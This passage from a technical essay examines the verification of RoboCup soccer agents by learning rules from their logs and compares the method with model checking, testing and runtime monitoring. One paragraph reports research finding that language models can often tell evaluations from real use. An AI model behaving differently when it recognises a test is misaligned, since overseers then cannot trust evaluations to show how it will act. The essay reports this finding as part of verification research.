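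Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in a follow-up also titled *STL*, tried to help people by making them work through examples. Each of the 55 participants judged ten specifications in a similar game, this time with two possible answers, so guessing would give 50%. One group answered directly. The others first had to draw paths for the robot that met the specification. They needed three winning paths to answer "valid" or one losing path to answer "invalid". Some of them also had a program that checked whether their paths met the specification.

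| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No paths required | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Paths, without checking | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Paths, with checking | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy are not statistically significant, so drawing paths took much longer without clearly helping. The paths people drew may explain why. In the group without checking, when a specification was invalid, people who answered wrongly were more likely to have drawn paths that met it. They presumably found the three winning paths the task required and took these as confirmation, but there could still be a losing path that nobody had drawn. One participant avoided this mistake by imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught, which is a good way to look for a losing path.

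These results do not show how often designers misread a KULRoT tree. In the capture-the-flag task, participants had to consider every path a formula allowed over many steps. A KULRoT tree only relates one situation to one action, and its readers know the program. But they face the same temptation to approve, because most leaves describe behaviour they wanted, and a leaf that describes unwanted behaviour may look much like the others.

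Hurley and colleagues suggest having a program find and show the reader edge cases, where behaviour meets the requirements but violates the intention. A query that lists the snapshots breaking a rule does something similar for soccer logs. It returns 40 cases of a player going home too early, so the designers don't have to imagine one. However, it can return only cases that occurred in the game, and only for rules that somebody wrote. Siu and colleagues propose showing several specifications and asking which one is valid. A checker could do this by showing the designers the learned tree beside a version with one condition altered and asking which they intended. Neither group tested these suggestions.

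### When rules help and when they harm

People do better when they only have to apply a rule that is already correct. In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) define a program's comprehensibility as the share of new cases people classify correctly after studying it briefly. In one of their experiments, 78 cognitive science students who had taken a Prolog course answered seven questions about each of four short programs. One program used the name `p1` for "parent" and `p` for "grandparent", so the students had to work out what the names meant from the definitions. The 50 who gave `p` the right name averaged 6.56 correct answers out of seven, against 5.04 for the 23 who gave it a wrong one. The gap was wider for "ancestor", whose definition refers to itself, at 5.75 against 3.08. Stronger students may have been better at both tasks, so the figures do not prove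 that knowing the name caused the higher scores, but they do suggest that a checker should not leave learned conditions with names such as `p1`.

In a second experiment, people could not work out a relational concept from examples alone, but could apply the definition that an ILP system had learned from the same examples. This supports the Leuven idea of giving designers rules instead of raw logs. However, the participants only had to apply the definition, not judge whether it was the one its author had intended.

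The form of the rules also affects how well people understand them. Muggleton and colleagues describe two studies of this. In the first, by Lakkaraju and colleagues (2016), people described a class three times as accurately from sets of independent rules as from ordered lists, in which a rule applies only if all the rules before it have failed. Tilde's Prolog output is an ordered list, so designers have good reason to read the tree instead. Decision tables may be better still, because people in the second study, by Huysmans and colleagues (2011), answered questions faster, more accurately and more confidently with tables than with the other formats tested.

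Learned rules can also make people perform worse. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) taught people a disguised version of noughts and crosses. An ILP system had learned rules for winning in one, two or three of the player's own moves. For example, the rule for winning in two was to create two threats while leaving the opponent with none. One group saw positions with the correct answers, and the other also saw explanations based on the rules, in words and pictures. The main comparison was between 58 people recruited online, 29 in each group, whose initial scores were close to the average.

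The explanations made no difference for wins in one move and improved results for wins in two. For wins in three, people who had seen them did worse than those who had learned without them. Ai and colleagues explain this with what they call a cognitive window, meaning that a rule helps only if it is short enough for people to take in and applying it is easier than solving the problem directly. The online participants' written answers suggested that they could manage about two clauses of the learned program, and a group of students about four. The full rule for winning in three has seven clauses. The exact limits are uncertain, because the student group was too small to confirm the effect and three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses had found no consistent effect.

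The KULRoT trees have six leaves and at most four questions on any path, so they are probably small enough to read. A tree for the later RoboCup-98 players, who weighed many values against each other, might be too large to read. Ai and colleagues mention that chess experts struggled to understand a decision tree learned for endgames because it was so complex. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2022) found that people understand learned concepts better when they meet them in order of increasing complexity. A checker with a large tree could therefore explain `nearer_teammate` before showing designers a branch that combines it with marking and distance.

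### Designers who read about their own program

The people who checked the KULRoT players had also written them. They knew what the bucket was for, so they could trace a mixed leaf to its cause in the code. Outsiders with the same tree and Claudien's two rules would have seen that players who saw the ball outside their own area usually watched it but sometimes went home. They might not have known whether going home was a fault or a tactic.

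Knowing the program can also mislead a designer. Siu and colleagues describe experiments by Rick Vinter and others on computer scientists trained in Z, a formal specification language. When a specification referred to real things, the participants tended to reason from what they knew about those things instead of from the logic. Soccer terms can lead to the same mistake. A designer who sees `at_place` may think of a player in a good defensive position, although the condition may test only the distance to a fixed point. Meaningful names make rules easier to apply, but they also make a bad definition easier to overlook. A designer can guard against this by reading the definition of each condition along with the tree.

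Driessens and colleagues report no trial with outsiders, and no human readers in the experiments described here were asked to use a tree learned from an agent's log to find planted faults.

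## What does agreement between tree and intention establish?

Suppose the designers read the tree carefully and find that every branch describes what they wanted. Driessens and colleagues write that one can then consider the system "(partly) verified or validated", but not how large the part is. Strictly speaking, the designers know only that a short description of one logged game resembles their design. If they enter the team in a tournament on this basis, they are relying on a much stronger conclusion, that the players will behave as intended in games nobody has logged. To reach it, they have to assume that:

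- the tree is faithful, meaning that it closely reproduces what the players do;
- the logged game contained the situations that matter;
- the vocabulary can express the faults that matter;
- the players' beliefs about the field are close to the truth;
- the players behave the same way when nobody is logging them.

Any of these assumptions can be false without making the tree look worse.

### Accuracy on the snapshots used for learning

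The accuracies printed with the two soccer trees were measured on the same snapshots that Tilde used to build them. Such figures tend to be too high, because Tilde chose the questions and leaf labels to fit those snapshots. The effect is strongest in small leaves. Suppose that players in some situation shoot or pass with equal probability, and that three snapshots reach the leaf. Tilde labels the leaf with the more common action, so at least two of the three snapshots must match. The leaf's accuracy will be 75% on average, but its label will be right for only half of the new snapshots that reach it.

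This bias is negligible in a leaf with thousands of snapshots, so the 99.6% for `watch_ball` in the second tree is probably close to the true rate for games like the logged one.

Driessens and colleagues do not report testing either tree on a separate game. Blockeel and colleagues had a larger soccer log but did not measure accuracy on new soccer data. They judged the soccer trees mainly by whether an expert could interpret them.

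The Leuven group once tested a tree by letting players use it. The RoboCup-98 players had to estimate when they could reach a moving ball. Calculating this accurately, one simulation step at a time, was too slow, so the group trained a Tilde tree to predict the time from seven values, such as the ball's distance and speed. Players intercepted the ball in 59% of attempts with the tree and 63% with the calculation. A checker could test a tree of actions in the same way, by letting the tree control the players for several games. The second soccer tree matches 98.6% of its snapshots, so if a team controlled by that tree did clearly worse than the original players, the remaining 1.4% would have to include some important moments.

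### What fifteen snapshots can show

The leaf for shooting at goal contains 15 snapshots in the first tree and 48 in the second, all of them correct. This does not mean that the players never do anything else in that situation. If they do so at a rate e, the probability of seeing n independent snapshots without an error is (1 − e)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

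```
(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05,   so   e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)
```

The bound is about 18% for 15 snapshots and about 6% for 48. Judging from the first log alone, players might therefore do something other than shoot in as many as nearly one in five such situations.

The real bounds are weaker, because consecutive snapshots are not independent and several may come from the same shot. Driessens and colleagues do not report the number of separate shots. The table shows what the bounds would be if each shot had supplied three snapshots.

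| Leaf | Bound if all snapshots are independent | Bound with three snapshots per shot |
|---|---|---|
| First tree, 15 snapshots | 18% | 45% |
| Second tree, 48 snapshots | 6% | 17% |

Repeating examples adds little, as an experiment by Blockeel and colleagues illustrates. To measure Tilde's speed, they included descriptions of 188 molecules 512 times each, which made 96,256 examples. To get the same tree as before, they had to raise the minimum number of examples per leaf in proportion, because copies of a single molecule could otherwise have met it. Similarly, ten nearly identical snapshots of one long run to the ball can satisfy a minimum of ten.

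To show with 95% confidence that players make errors in fewer than 1% of shooting chances, the designers would need 299 independent chances without an error. At 16 shots a game, that would take 19 games. By contrast, one game produced over 7,000 snapshots of players who did not see the ball and had to look for it, so the log contains far more evidence about routine behaviour than about decisive moments such as shots.

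The designers also have to start counting again after every change to the program. After the bucket repair, for example, errors in the `search_ball` leaf rose from 1 to 138.

### Why a stable tree is not enough

In Blockeel and colleagues' test with the larger soccer log (about 100 megabytes), the tree stayed the same from 20,000 snapshots upward. It may seem reassuring when adding more data doesn't change the tree.

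| Snapshots | Learning time | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 24 minutes | simpler |
| 20,000 | 1.2 hours | final |
| 40,000 | 2.6 hours | final |
| 50,000 | 1.8 hours | final |
| 60,000 | 3.8 hours | final |
| 70,000 | 8.1 hours | final |
| 88,594 | 14.0 hours | final |

The times rise unevenly, possibly because of how the Prolog system managed its memory. Blockeel and colleagues concluded that about 20,000 snapshots are enough to learn from in this domain.

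The logged snapshots may be enough to learn the players' usual behaviour, but that doesn't show they are enough for rare situations. A situation that accounts for 20 snapshots in 20,000 would account for about 89 in the full log, and a separate branch for it may still bring too little gain for Tilde to keep it. A situation that never occurred in the logged games cannot affect the tree. If the players wrote this log at the same rate as the earlier one, it covers only about five games. Something that happens in one game out of ten would then have a 59% chance of not appearing in any of the five.

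The same paper gives a clearer example using artificial data. Tilde had to learn the names of poker hands, from "nothing" to "four of a kind", and Blockeel and colleagues tested each tree on 100,000 new hands.

| Hands used for learning | Errors in 100,000 new hands |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1,178 |
| 1,000 | 156 |
| 3,000 | 156 |
| 10,000 | 24 |
| 30,000 | 24 |
| 100,000 | 0 |

The tree's overall accuracy was 99.976%, and tripling the data from 10,000 to 30,000 hands made no difference. That accuracy means about 24 errors in 100,000 hands, which is also about how often an ordinary pack of cards produces four of a kind, so the tree was probably wrong about every one of those hands. Someone who stopped at 30,000 hands might have thought that the tree was finished. Blockeel and colleagues likewise attribute the later improvement to very rare classes that smaller data sets may not contain.

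Random tests of an agent can miss rare faults in the same way. Winikoff (2010), in *Assurance of Agent Systems*, tested a simulated robot that collects rubbish on a grid and takes it to bins. A hundred random starting situations revealed two kinds of error, and a thousand revealed four. One of the four occurred only when a square held 3 units of rubbish, the robot believed it held 1, and the robot could carry at least 3. Winikoff could tell that a hundred tests were too few because he had also run all 35,840,000 starting situations within certain limits on a four-square grid.

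Nobody can list every situation in a soccer game like this. Walkinshaw points out in *Assessing Test Adequacy for Black-Box Systems without Specifications* that a tester with neither a specification nor access to the code has no basis for estimating how many tests are needed or how complete a set of tests is. The Leuven designers could read their own code, but "play good football" was not a specification from which they could work out how many tests they needed.

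### Faults that the vocabulary cannot express

A condition missing from the vocabulary often produces a mixed leaf, so the designers can see that something needs explaining. If the vocabulary has only one name for two different actions, the tree may show no sign of the problem. In the second tree, the leaf `passtobuddy` is correct for 85 of 85 snapshots, but the name covers both good and bad passes. The leaf would look the same if every pass had gone to a teammate with an opponent standing next to him. Likewise, the 48 correct snapshots of `shoottogoal` may include shots aimed straight at the goalkeeper. A designer who agrees that a player should shoot when it has the ball near the opponents' goal has not checked how it shoots.

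Timing faults can also be missing from the log. The simulation advances every 0.1 seconds, but the players recorded a snapshot only every 0.4 seconds. A player that always reacted 0.2 seconds late could lose the ball because of the delay, yet its log would often show the same sequence of actions as that of a player that reacted at once.

Designers can look for such gaps by taking a leaf they are happy with and asking how a bad player could still reach it. For `passtobuddy`, a bad player could pass to a marked teammate, so designers might split the action into passes to marked and unmarked teammates.

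### A player that is wrong about the ball

Even a good vocabulary cannot reveal a false belief if the log contains only beliefs. Suppose that player 5's area extends from −45 to −25 along the length of the field. The ball is at (−20, 10), outside this area, so the designers want the player to watch it. But the player has misjudged the distance and writes this record:

```
ball(-28.0, 10.0, 1200).
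mynumber(5).
rctime(1200).
moveto(-28.0, 10.0).
actiontime(1200).
```

From these facts, Prolog derives that the ball is in the player's area and that the player is moving to it, so the snapshot counts as correct in the `movetoball` leaf. But the player has actually left its position to run to a spot 8 units from the ball. A hundred such cases would add a hundred snapshots counted as correct to the leaf, giving the designers more apparent evidence that the player behaves as intended.

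Driessens and colleagues describe one way such errors can arise. A message about what a player sees may date from the middle of an action, such as halfway through a turn, and the player may wrongly take it to show the situation after the action. The RoboCup-98 players estimated when each action would end, so they could wait for newer information before choosing their next action.

The log also records what a player tried to do, not whether it succeeded. A player may give the command to move somewhere and never arrive because another player is in the way. A tree could describe perfectly when the RoboCup-98 players decided to intercept the ball, even though more than a third of their attempts failed.

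A proof can also be misleading if it checks beliefs instead of facts. Winikoff first defined his robot's goal as having no rubbish left in the robot's own view of the grid, and argued informally that the program always reaches this goal. He then ran the program with views that differed from the real grid. When the robot wrongly believed that a dirty square was clean, it never went there and finished with rubbish still on the grid. When it believed a clean square had rubbish, it could keep trying to pick the rubbish up forever. Winikoff concludes that the goal should refer to the real grid. He takes the general principle from the software researcher Daniel Jackson, who would define the safety of a radiation machine by the dose the patient receives, not the dose the software computes.

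In simulated soccer, for example, a checker can build two trees from the same actions, one using the positions the players believed and the other using the real positions from the simulator. If the `movetoball` leaf is 98% accurate with believed positions but only 80% with real ones, the players are choosing consistently but often acting on false information. The designers would then need to fix the players' perception but could leave the rules for choosing actions unchanged.

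### Players that behave differently when observed

Logging can change how a real-time program behaves, because writing each record takes time. The effect on the KULRoT players was probably small, because eleven players wrote only 14 megabytes in ten minutes, or about 2 kilobytes per second each. Designers can check for an effect by playing some games without logging and comparing the results and the players' movements with those of logged games.

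Nothing in the published description suggests that a KULRoT player could tell a test game from a tournament game. It is safer to assume that soccer programs can't tell when they are being tested than to assume the same of language models. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins et al., 2025) found that leading models could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use much better than chance, so a model's behaviour in a test it can recognise may not be a good guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

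### What one discrepancy is worth

A defender of the Leuven method can accept all of these limits and reply that its purpose is to find faults. Weyuker (1986), in *Axiomatizing software test data adequacy*, describes the purpose of testing in general as uncovering errors, not certifying that a program is correct. Finding faults requires far fewer assumptions. About 900 snapshots in the first soccer log recorded players going home when they should have been watching the ball. Once the designers had traced this to the bucket, they knew that the program had a fault, regardless of how many other situations the log had missed, and a single real discrepancy would have been enough to show it.

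This reply is a convincing defence of using the method, but it does not justify calling a system verified when no discrepancies turn up. According to Driessens and colleagues, designers stop checking when they are satisfied with the learned rules. By stopping then, they treat agreement as evidence that the program is good enough.

The strength of this evidence depends on how likely the tree was to reveal a fault if there was one. Suppose the designers think there is a 50% chance that the program has a certain fault, and that a program without it always produces a tree that matches the design. If the tree would reveal the fault 80% of the time, a matching tree reduces the chance of the fault to 17%. If the tree would reveal it only 10% of the time, the chance falls only to 47%.

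A fault like the bucket belongs in the first group, because the bucket affected hundreds of snapshots and the vocabulary could express both the situation and the wrong action. For such faults, a program whose tree matches the design can fairly be called "partly verified". A fault that appears once in twenty games, or one in the players' perception, belongs in the second group, and a matching tree should hardly change anyone's estimate of whether it is present. The figures of 80% and 10% are invented, and Driessens and colleagues give no measurements to replace them.

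### Testing the tree on other games

The simplest way for the designers to make agreement more informative is to keep some games out of the learning data and measure the tree's accuracy on them, leaf by leaf. They should set aside whole games rather than random snapshots. Otherwise many test snapshots would have a near-copy from 0.4 seconds earlier in the learning data, and the test would be too easy.

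Fraser and Walkinshaw (2015), in *Assessing and generating test sets in terms of behavioural adequacy*, use this kind of check to judge tests of ordinary programs. They build on Weyuker's 1983 proposal that a set of tests has explored a program's behaviour well if someone can learn an accurate model of the program from it. When there are few tests, they use cross-validation, which divides the examples into groups, leaves out one group at a time, learns a model from the others, tests it on the group left out and averages the results. With ten soccer games, Tilde would learn ten trees, each from nine games, and the designers would test each tree on the remaining game.

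Statistical guarantees for learned models generally assume that new cases arise in the same way as the ones used for learning. If the team played all ten games against the same weak opponent, a tree could therefore predict every left-out game well and still be wrong about games against a strong one.

Fraser and Walkinshaw also warn that "correct" has two meanings here. A learned model is correct if it gives the same outputs as the program, even unwanted ones, while a program is correct if it does what the developer intended. A tree that scores 99% on new games may therefore be describing a bad player very accurately. Testing on other games can establish that the tree is faithful, but the designers still have to decide whether the behaviour it describes is what they want.

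### Choosing the situations

Designers can create rare situations instead of waiting for them to occur. Fraser and Walkinshaw illustrate why this matters with a small program that sorts people into categories by body mass index. Five tests are enough to run every branch and every path through its code, but none uses a person with an index between 21 and 25, so they miss a fault that makes the program call such people overweight instead of normal. Similarly, every leaf of a soccer tree can contain many snapshots without any coming from the part of the field where the player goes wrong.

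The designers could divide the field into 70 squares and start a short simulated game with the ball in each one, with the player at home and away from home, and with and without an opponent nearby. Rare combinations would then appear as often as common ones among the 280 starting situations. Winikoff's results suggest that a small but systematic set can reveal a lot, since he found the same errors on a two-by-two grid as on a two-by-four grid. But the designers should keep these snapshots separate from those of normal games. Otherwise the figures in the leaves would no longer show how often the players do something in practice.

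Letting the learned tree guide the choice of situations can improve the check further. The checker learns a tree, finds the parts with little support, creates situations that fall under them, adds the players' responses to the log and learns again. Machine-learning researchers call this active learning. The Leuven group knew of the idea. Driessens and colleagues mention earlier work, some of it by De Raedt, that used learning programs to generate test cases for verification and validation, but they don't report doing this with the soccer players.

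The shooting leaf would be a good place to start. Suppose the log contains shots from 10 units from the goal and passes from 30, but nothing in between. The checker places a player with the ball 20 units from the goal. If it shoots, the next trial is at 25 units, and if it passes, at 15. Five trials narrow the gap from 20 units to less than 1, and the designers can then compare the result with the distance they had in mind. This works only if the player has a single threshold and always makes the same choice in the same situation. If its choice also depends on where the goalkeeper is, the checker has to repeat the trials with the goalkeeper in different places.

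The checker can test a player's response to a situation like this in two ways. Feeding the facts directly into the part of the program that chooses actions is fast but tests only the choice. Setting up the scene in the simulator and letting the player perceive it also tests whether the player estimates the distances correctly. With the first method, the checker must also supply any internal state. A test that always set the bucket counter to its full value would never have shown a player going home because the counter had run out.

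There is some evidence that this kind of loop helps with ordinary software. Fraser and Walkinshaw tried it on 18 Java components and found more faults with tests chosen to make the learned model accurate than with tests chosen only to cover the code. But Papadopoulos and Walkinshaw (2015) note in *Black-Box Test Generation from Inferred Models* that, although the idea is over 30 years old, there is little evidence about which learning algorithms work best or how good the resulting tests are.

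It is also unclear when to stop testing. Fraser and Walkinshaw describe some loops that end only when the model is provably exact, which is rarely feasible, and others that end when time runs out or no new test contradicts the model. The designers of a soccer team could set a target for each leaf, such as 299 separate situations without an error for shooting decisions and far fewer for decisions about where to look for the ball.

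## What does this add to model checking, testing and monitoring?

Players may meet a situation that occurred in none of the logged games, however many the designers log. Model checking covers such situations for systems small enough to search completely. The user writes a finite-state description of the system and a property it should have. A program called a model checker then examines every possible run of the described system. If a run breaks the property, the program prints it as a counterexample. Otherwise, the property holds for all runs, including those nobody has observed.

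Model checking can prove that a system satisfies a property, which logs cannot do, however many there are. But somebody has to write the property before the search starts, and most automated tests and runtime monitors also need properties written in advance. The comparison with the Leuven method therefore depends on whether the designers would have written down the property that their players broke.

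### Searching every state

*Model checking agent programming languages* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2011) presents a model checker for programs whose agents have explicit beliefs, goals and intentions. It extends Java PathFinder, which runs a Java program on a special virtual machine. Where the program could continue in several ways, for instance because either of two agents could act first, the machine follows one, then returns and follows the next. It also turns back when it reaches a state it has reached before, because it has already explored what can follow.

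Users can write properties about an agent's beliefs, goals, intentions and last action, and about facts in its environment, and join them with words such as "always" and "until". For the KULRoT players, whose bucket counter was meant to send them home at intervals, a suitable property would be:

```
always( believes(5, ball_outside_area) and not believes(5, bucket_was_empty)
        → not last_action(5, moveback) )
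```

In words, if player 5 believes that the ball is outside its area, it does not go home unless the bucket has run out. The condition `bucket_was_empty` has to refer to the moment of the decision, because the program refilled the bucket when it sent the player home. Immediately after a permitted move, the bucket is full and the last action is still `moveback`, so a property that tested the bucket's current value would wrongly report a violation by a correct player.

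The search also has to include the agents' surroundings. Dennis and colleagues point out that for robots in the real world, the user must write a simplified environment in Java, and the proof covers only that simplification. If the simplified soccer field delivered every message instantly, the proof would not cover players who act on late information.

The main difficulty is the number of states, which grew exponentially as Dennis and colleagues added agents in their experiments. Most of their examples were small auctions and task allocations. One property they checked was that the highest bidder eventually believes it has won. In another example, two robots had to find and burn two pieces of rubbish on a five-by-five grid. Checking one property took nine hours and 23,655 states, partly because the tool was slow. An earlier version written for the model checker Spin took 65 seconds, although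 it had 333,413 states.

A complete soccer game is far larger. If each player's bucket could independently hold any value from 0 to 100, the eleven buckets alone would have about 10²² combinations. But the bucket fault involved only one player at a time, so a checker could model a single player and reduce the field to five yes/no facts:

- whether the player sees the ball;
- whether the ball is in its area;
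- whether it has the ball;
- whether the ball is near the opponents' goal;
- whether the player is at home.

With 101 bucket values, this gives 32 × 101 = 3,232 states, multiplied by the number of possible states of the program's other memory. If the five facts may change freely at every step, the search includes everything that could happen on a real field, but also many impossible events, such as a ball crossing the pitch in a tenth of a second. The checker would have to discard counterexamples that depend on such events.

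One common way of reducing the number of states could have hidden this fault. Dennis and colleagues configure the model checker to ignore counters and statistics that are not really part of an agent's state, because otherwise it explores equivalent states separately. The bucket looks like such a counter, but it affects what the player does. If the model checker had ignored it, two states differing only in whether the bucket was full would have counted as the same, and the search might have backtracked before it reached the fault.

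### Testing and monitoring

Automated testing avoids the problem of size by running the real program a limited number of times. Koeman, Hindriks and Jonker, in *Automating Failure Detection in Cognitive Agent Programs*, describe a framework in which the tester attaches conditions to a module, a part of the agent's program that groups related goals, plans or rules. Besides conditions that must hold when the module starts or ends, the tester can use two forms that apply while it runs:

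- `never A` fails as soon as A is true;
- `A leadsto B` fails if A was true at some moment and B was not true at any later moment before the test ended.

Koeman and colleagues tried this on 20 programs in which agents fetch and deliver packages. An earlier researcher had found 82 failures by inspecting the programs' logs and behaviour. The tests found 72 of these and 20 new ones, bringing the total to 102. The other ten known failures still needed manual inspection because they occurred only when someone paused an agent while its environment kept running.

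Fourteen of the 20 new failures came from conditions that a tester can write almost mechanically. One condition is that an agent must come to believe any fact it perceives. Another is that an agent must not have two goals at once when it should have only one of that type, such as two different rooms to visit. Testers can therefore find faults they did not specifically foresee, as long as the faults are of a familiar kind.

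The bucket fault is a wrong choice of action, a kind of fault that takes more thought. Koeman and colleagues offer the template `never done(action) ∧ reason` for such faults, but the tester has to supply the reason the action would be wrong. They acknowledge that finding such reasons is an important question, and suggest looking in the design documents, the agent's observed behaviour and the program's own rules.

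A failed test is more useful than a tree for finding faulty code. The framework stops at the first violation and shows which instruction the agent was executing. This led directly to the faulty code for 63 of 82 failures in the first set of programs, but for only 13 of 53 in a second set of ten programs, which had to meet more requirements. A tree shows how often a player misbehaves and in which situations, but it doesn't refer to the code.

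Passing a test shows only that the condition held in the runs performed. In their survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019) conclude that testing and simulation alone are not enough to ensure that autonomous robots are correct.

Runtime verification checks a running system against a stated property. A program called a monitor reads events as they occur and reports any that break the property. In *RV4JaCa*, Engelmann, Panisson and colleagues (2022) built a monitor for agents that help hospital staff allocate beds. Their software intercepts every message between agents and sends it to the monitor. After a violation, a special agent can warn the agents involved, so the system has a chance to recover during the same run.

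One of their two example properties requires an agent to answer a question before the conversation continues:

```
{let ag1, ag2; question(ag1, ag2) answer(ag2, ag1)}*
```

The variables stand for any two agents, so the property doesn't have to change when a new agent joins. The star means the pattern can repeat. As printed, the pattern seems too strict for a busy system. If agent A asks B a question and C asks D another before B answers, a monitor enforcing the pattern would treat the second question as a violation, although no agent has done anything wrong.

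Engelmann and colleagues monitor only messages and leave monitoring the agents' beliefs to future work. A soccer player can run home without sending a message about it, so a monitor for the bucket fault would have to read the players' snapshots instead. Like logging, this monitor would take some processing time. Engelmann and colleagues do not report how much theirs slows the agents.

| Method | What the user supplies | What a clean result establishes | Main cost |
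|---|---|---|---|
| Model checking | A finite model of the agents and their surroundings, and a property | No run of the model breaks the property | The number of states |
| Automated testing | A program that runs, situations to run it in, and conditions | No condition failed in the runs performed | Writing the conditions and repeating the runs |
| Runtime verification | Access to events in the running system, and a property | The current run has not broken the property so far | Processing during the run |
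| Learning rules from logs | Logs and a vocabulary | The rules fit the logged behaviour to the accuracy shown | Reading and judging the rules |

### Would anyone have written the right property?

The KULRoT designers had one definite requirement, that a moving player head for the ball or for home. A model checker, test or monitor that used only this requirement would have missed the bucket fault, because a player who goes home at the wrong time still meets it.

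The next table shows some other properties that the designers might have written, using a shortened form of Koeman and colleagues' notation.

| Property | Does the bucket fault break it? |
|---|---|
| `ball_outside_area leadsto done(watch_ball)` | No, the player watches the ball again later |
| `bucket_was_empty leadsto done(moveback)` | No, the player does go home, but late |
| When the bucket runs out, the player goes home within 5 steps | Only if the delay is longer than 5 steps |
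| `never done(moveback) ∧ ball_outside_area ∧ not(bucket_was_empty)` | Yes |

The first two are probably the most natural, because they describe what the players are supposed to do. A tester would also get the second by copying the condition from the program's own rule for going home. Both would pass, since `leadsto` sets no deadline. To catch the fault, the designers had to think of a deadline or forbid an action that was acceptable at other times.

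Even a small vocabulary allows many possible prohibitions. The first soccer tree uses five questions. For each question, a condition can require "yes", require "no" or leave the question out, which gives 3⁵ = 243 situations. Combined with the eight actions that remained after the group dropped `none`, these give 1,944 possible `never` conditions. The designers could have run them all on the log, but a great many would have failed because players were behaving correctly. For example, "never watch the ball when it is outside the area" fails whenever a player does what it should. Somebody would still have had to separate these failures from the ones caused by unwanted behaviour. A tree reduces this work to reading six leaves and noticing that one is much less accurate than the others.

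It is hard to know whether the group would have thought of the right condition without the tree. They had written the counter and put a question about it into the vocabulary, so they knew that it mattered, and a careful tester might well have asked whether players responded to it promptly. But Driessens and colleagues report no earlier requirement that forbade the behaviour. They describe the players as going home when they were "not supposed to", which suggests that the designers recognised this as wrong as soon as they saw it. It is often easier to judge a description of what a player does than to list in advance everything it must not do.

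The main advantage of induction is that the designers do not have to guess how the program relates the concepts that might matter, such as the ball, the area and the bucket. They still have to name those concepts, and induction does not give them a proof. If a model checker searched the small model of one player and found no violation, it would rule out the fault for every sequence of events in that model. An accurate leaf in the second tree shows only that the fault was rare or absent in one game.

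There would be less reason to use induction if designers could fully specify good play. Some researchers have tried to formalise parts of it. Luckcuck and colleagues list one project that expressed basic concepts of football theory in Readylog, a logical language, to describe tactics for RoboCup robots. Two others modelled soccer robots using state machines and Petri nets, which are diagrams of how a system moves between conditions. Such models can provide properties to check, but a description of standard tactics is unlikely to include a counter that one team invented for its own players.

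### Specifications recovered from a telephone switch

The strongest precedent for learning specifications from behaviour comes from ordinary software. In *Recovering Software Specifications with Inductive Logic Programming*, Cohen (1994) studied a system of more than a million lines of C. His aim was to help people understand the software, not to find faults in it. In *Software discovery system*, a patent on the method, Cohen explains that the original developers of old programs have often left and that the documentation is out of date. He cites an estimate that maintainers of large old programs spend more than half their time learning how the programs work.

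The patent applies the method to a telephone switch with a large internal database. Users saw the data through views, which are tables computed from the stored ones, and each view had its own C code. An engineer added print statements to this code so that whenever the program produced a row of a view, it also recorded the stored rows it had used. The engineer then ran the program on representative cases, and an ILP system searched for a rule that explained every recorded row.

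For an invented example, suppose that the trace contains these two facts, the first from a stored table and the second from a view:

```
subscriber(17, smith, line4, active).
customer(smith, line4).
```

If the other rows follow the same pattern, the learner can propose:

```
customer(Name, Line) :- subscriber(Id, Name, Line, Status).
```

A maintainer can read this line much faster than the code behind it, which ran to 2,900 lines for some of the real views. The user also supplied constraints on the form of the rules, such as requiring every variable in the view to appear somewhere in the stored data. Without such constraints, the learner would have had too many candidates to search.

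An existing ILP system, Grendel2, recovered specifications for about a third of the modules in Cohen's test set, with high precision and recall. Cohen then extended the learner in two ways. The first extension let it return several candidate specifications instead of choosing one, which helps when more than one fits the trace. In the invented example, if every subscriber in the trace is active, the view might include all subscribers or only active ones. The second let a specification state that one value determines another, which is useful when the code converts values, for instance by replacing a zero with an empty string.

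With both extensions, Cohen obtained specifications for nearly two thirds of the modules, with perfect recall and precision above 60%. Since the learner could now return several candidates, it presumably found all the correct ones but also returned a fair number of wrong ones. A maintainer would still have to choose among them, and would have no candidates at all for more than a third of the modules. Cohen's patent therefore recommends the method for a first analysis, with other tools for the programs on which it fails.

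These results show that the approach can work on large industrial software, but the success rate may not carry over to soccer players. A database view usually follows an exact rule, so the learner can reject any candidate that fails to explain a recorded row, whereas a player's log contains noise and delays. The recovered specifications also left out some of what the code did, such as handling errors and checking that updates kept the database consistent, so they would not have shown a fault in those parts.

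Later researchers applied the same idea to software libraries, collections of functions that other programs call. They ran small tests on a library, recorded how its operations behaved, and used ILP to learn rules from the results. Programmers could then turn these rules into checks on whether other programs used the library properly.

Learning can also suggest what to test. The work on generating test cases that Driessens and colleagues mention includes some by Bergadano. Bergadano and Gunetti saw a broader use for ILP in software engineering, as a source of techniques for constructing programs from incomplete specifications. An incomplete set of examples usually fits several programs or rules, so a good test is one on which they disagree. For instance, placing the goalkeeper off his line would separate the two shooting rules that differ only over his position.

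### Turning learned rules into properties

Once the designers have approved a learned rule, they can use it as the property to check in a test, monitor or model checker. For example, the first soccer tree contains the rule that a player who does not see the ball searches for it. Players broke this rule more often after the bucket repair. A monitor that counted exceptions to the rule would have reported the change during the first game with the new program, without anyone having to learn a second tree and compare it with the first.

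The monitor would need a tolerance, because a `never` condition would already have failed on the single exception in the first log. The designers could, for example, allow exceptions in up to 0.1% of snapshots. The observed rate rose from about 0.01% to 1.9%, which would have triggered the alarm. A model checker that works with "always" and "never" has no such tolerance, so the designers would first have to find out what caused the one exception and either correct the program or add a condition to the rule. If the model checker then found no counterexample, the rule learned from one game would be proved for every run of the model.

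Designers have to approve a learned rule before it is proved, because neither a proof nor an accurate leaf shows that the rule is desirable. If a program automatically converted every learned rule into a property, any existing faults the rules describe would become requirements, and later repairs would violate them.

Learning can help after a model checker has found a violation, too. Alrajeh, Russo and colleagues (2011), in *Integrating Model Checking and Inductive Logic Programming*, observe that a counterexample shows the symptom of an error but not its cause, and that a correction made by hand may fail or break something else. They propose a loop in which an ILP system learns the correction:

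1. The model checker finds a run that violates the property, and also produces one that satisfies it.
2. A translator turns the model and both runs into a logic program.
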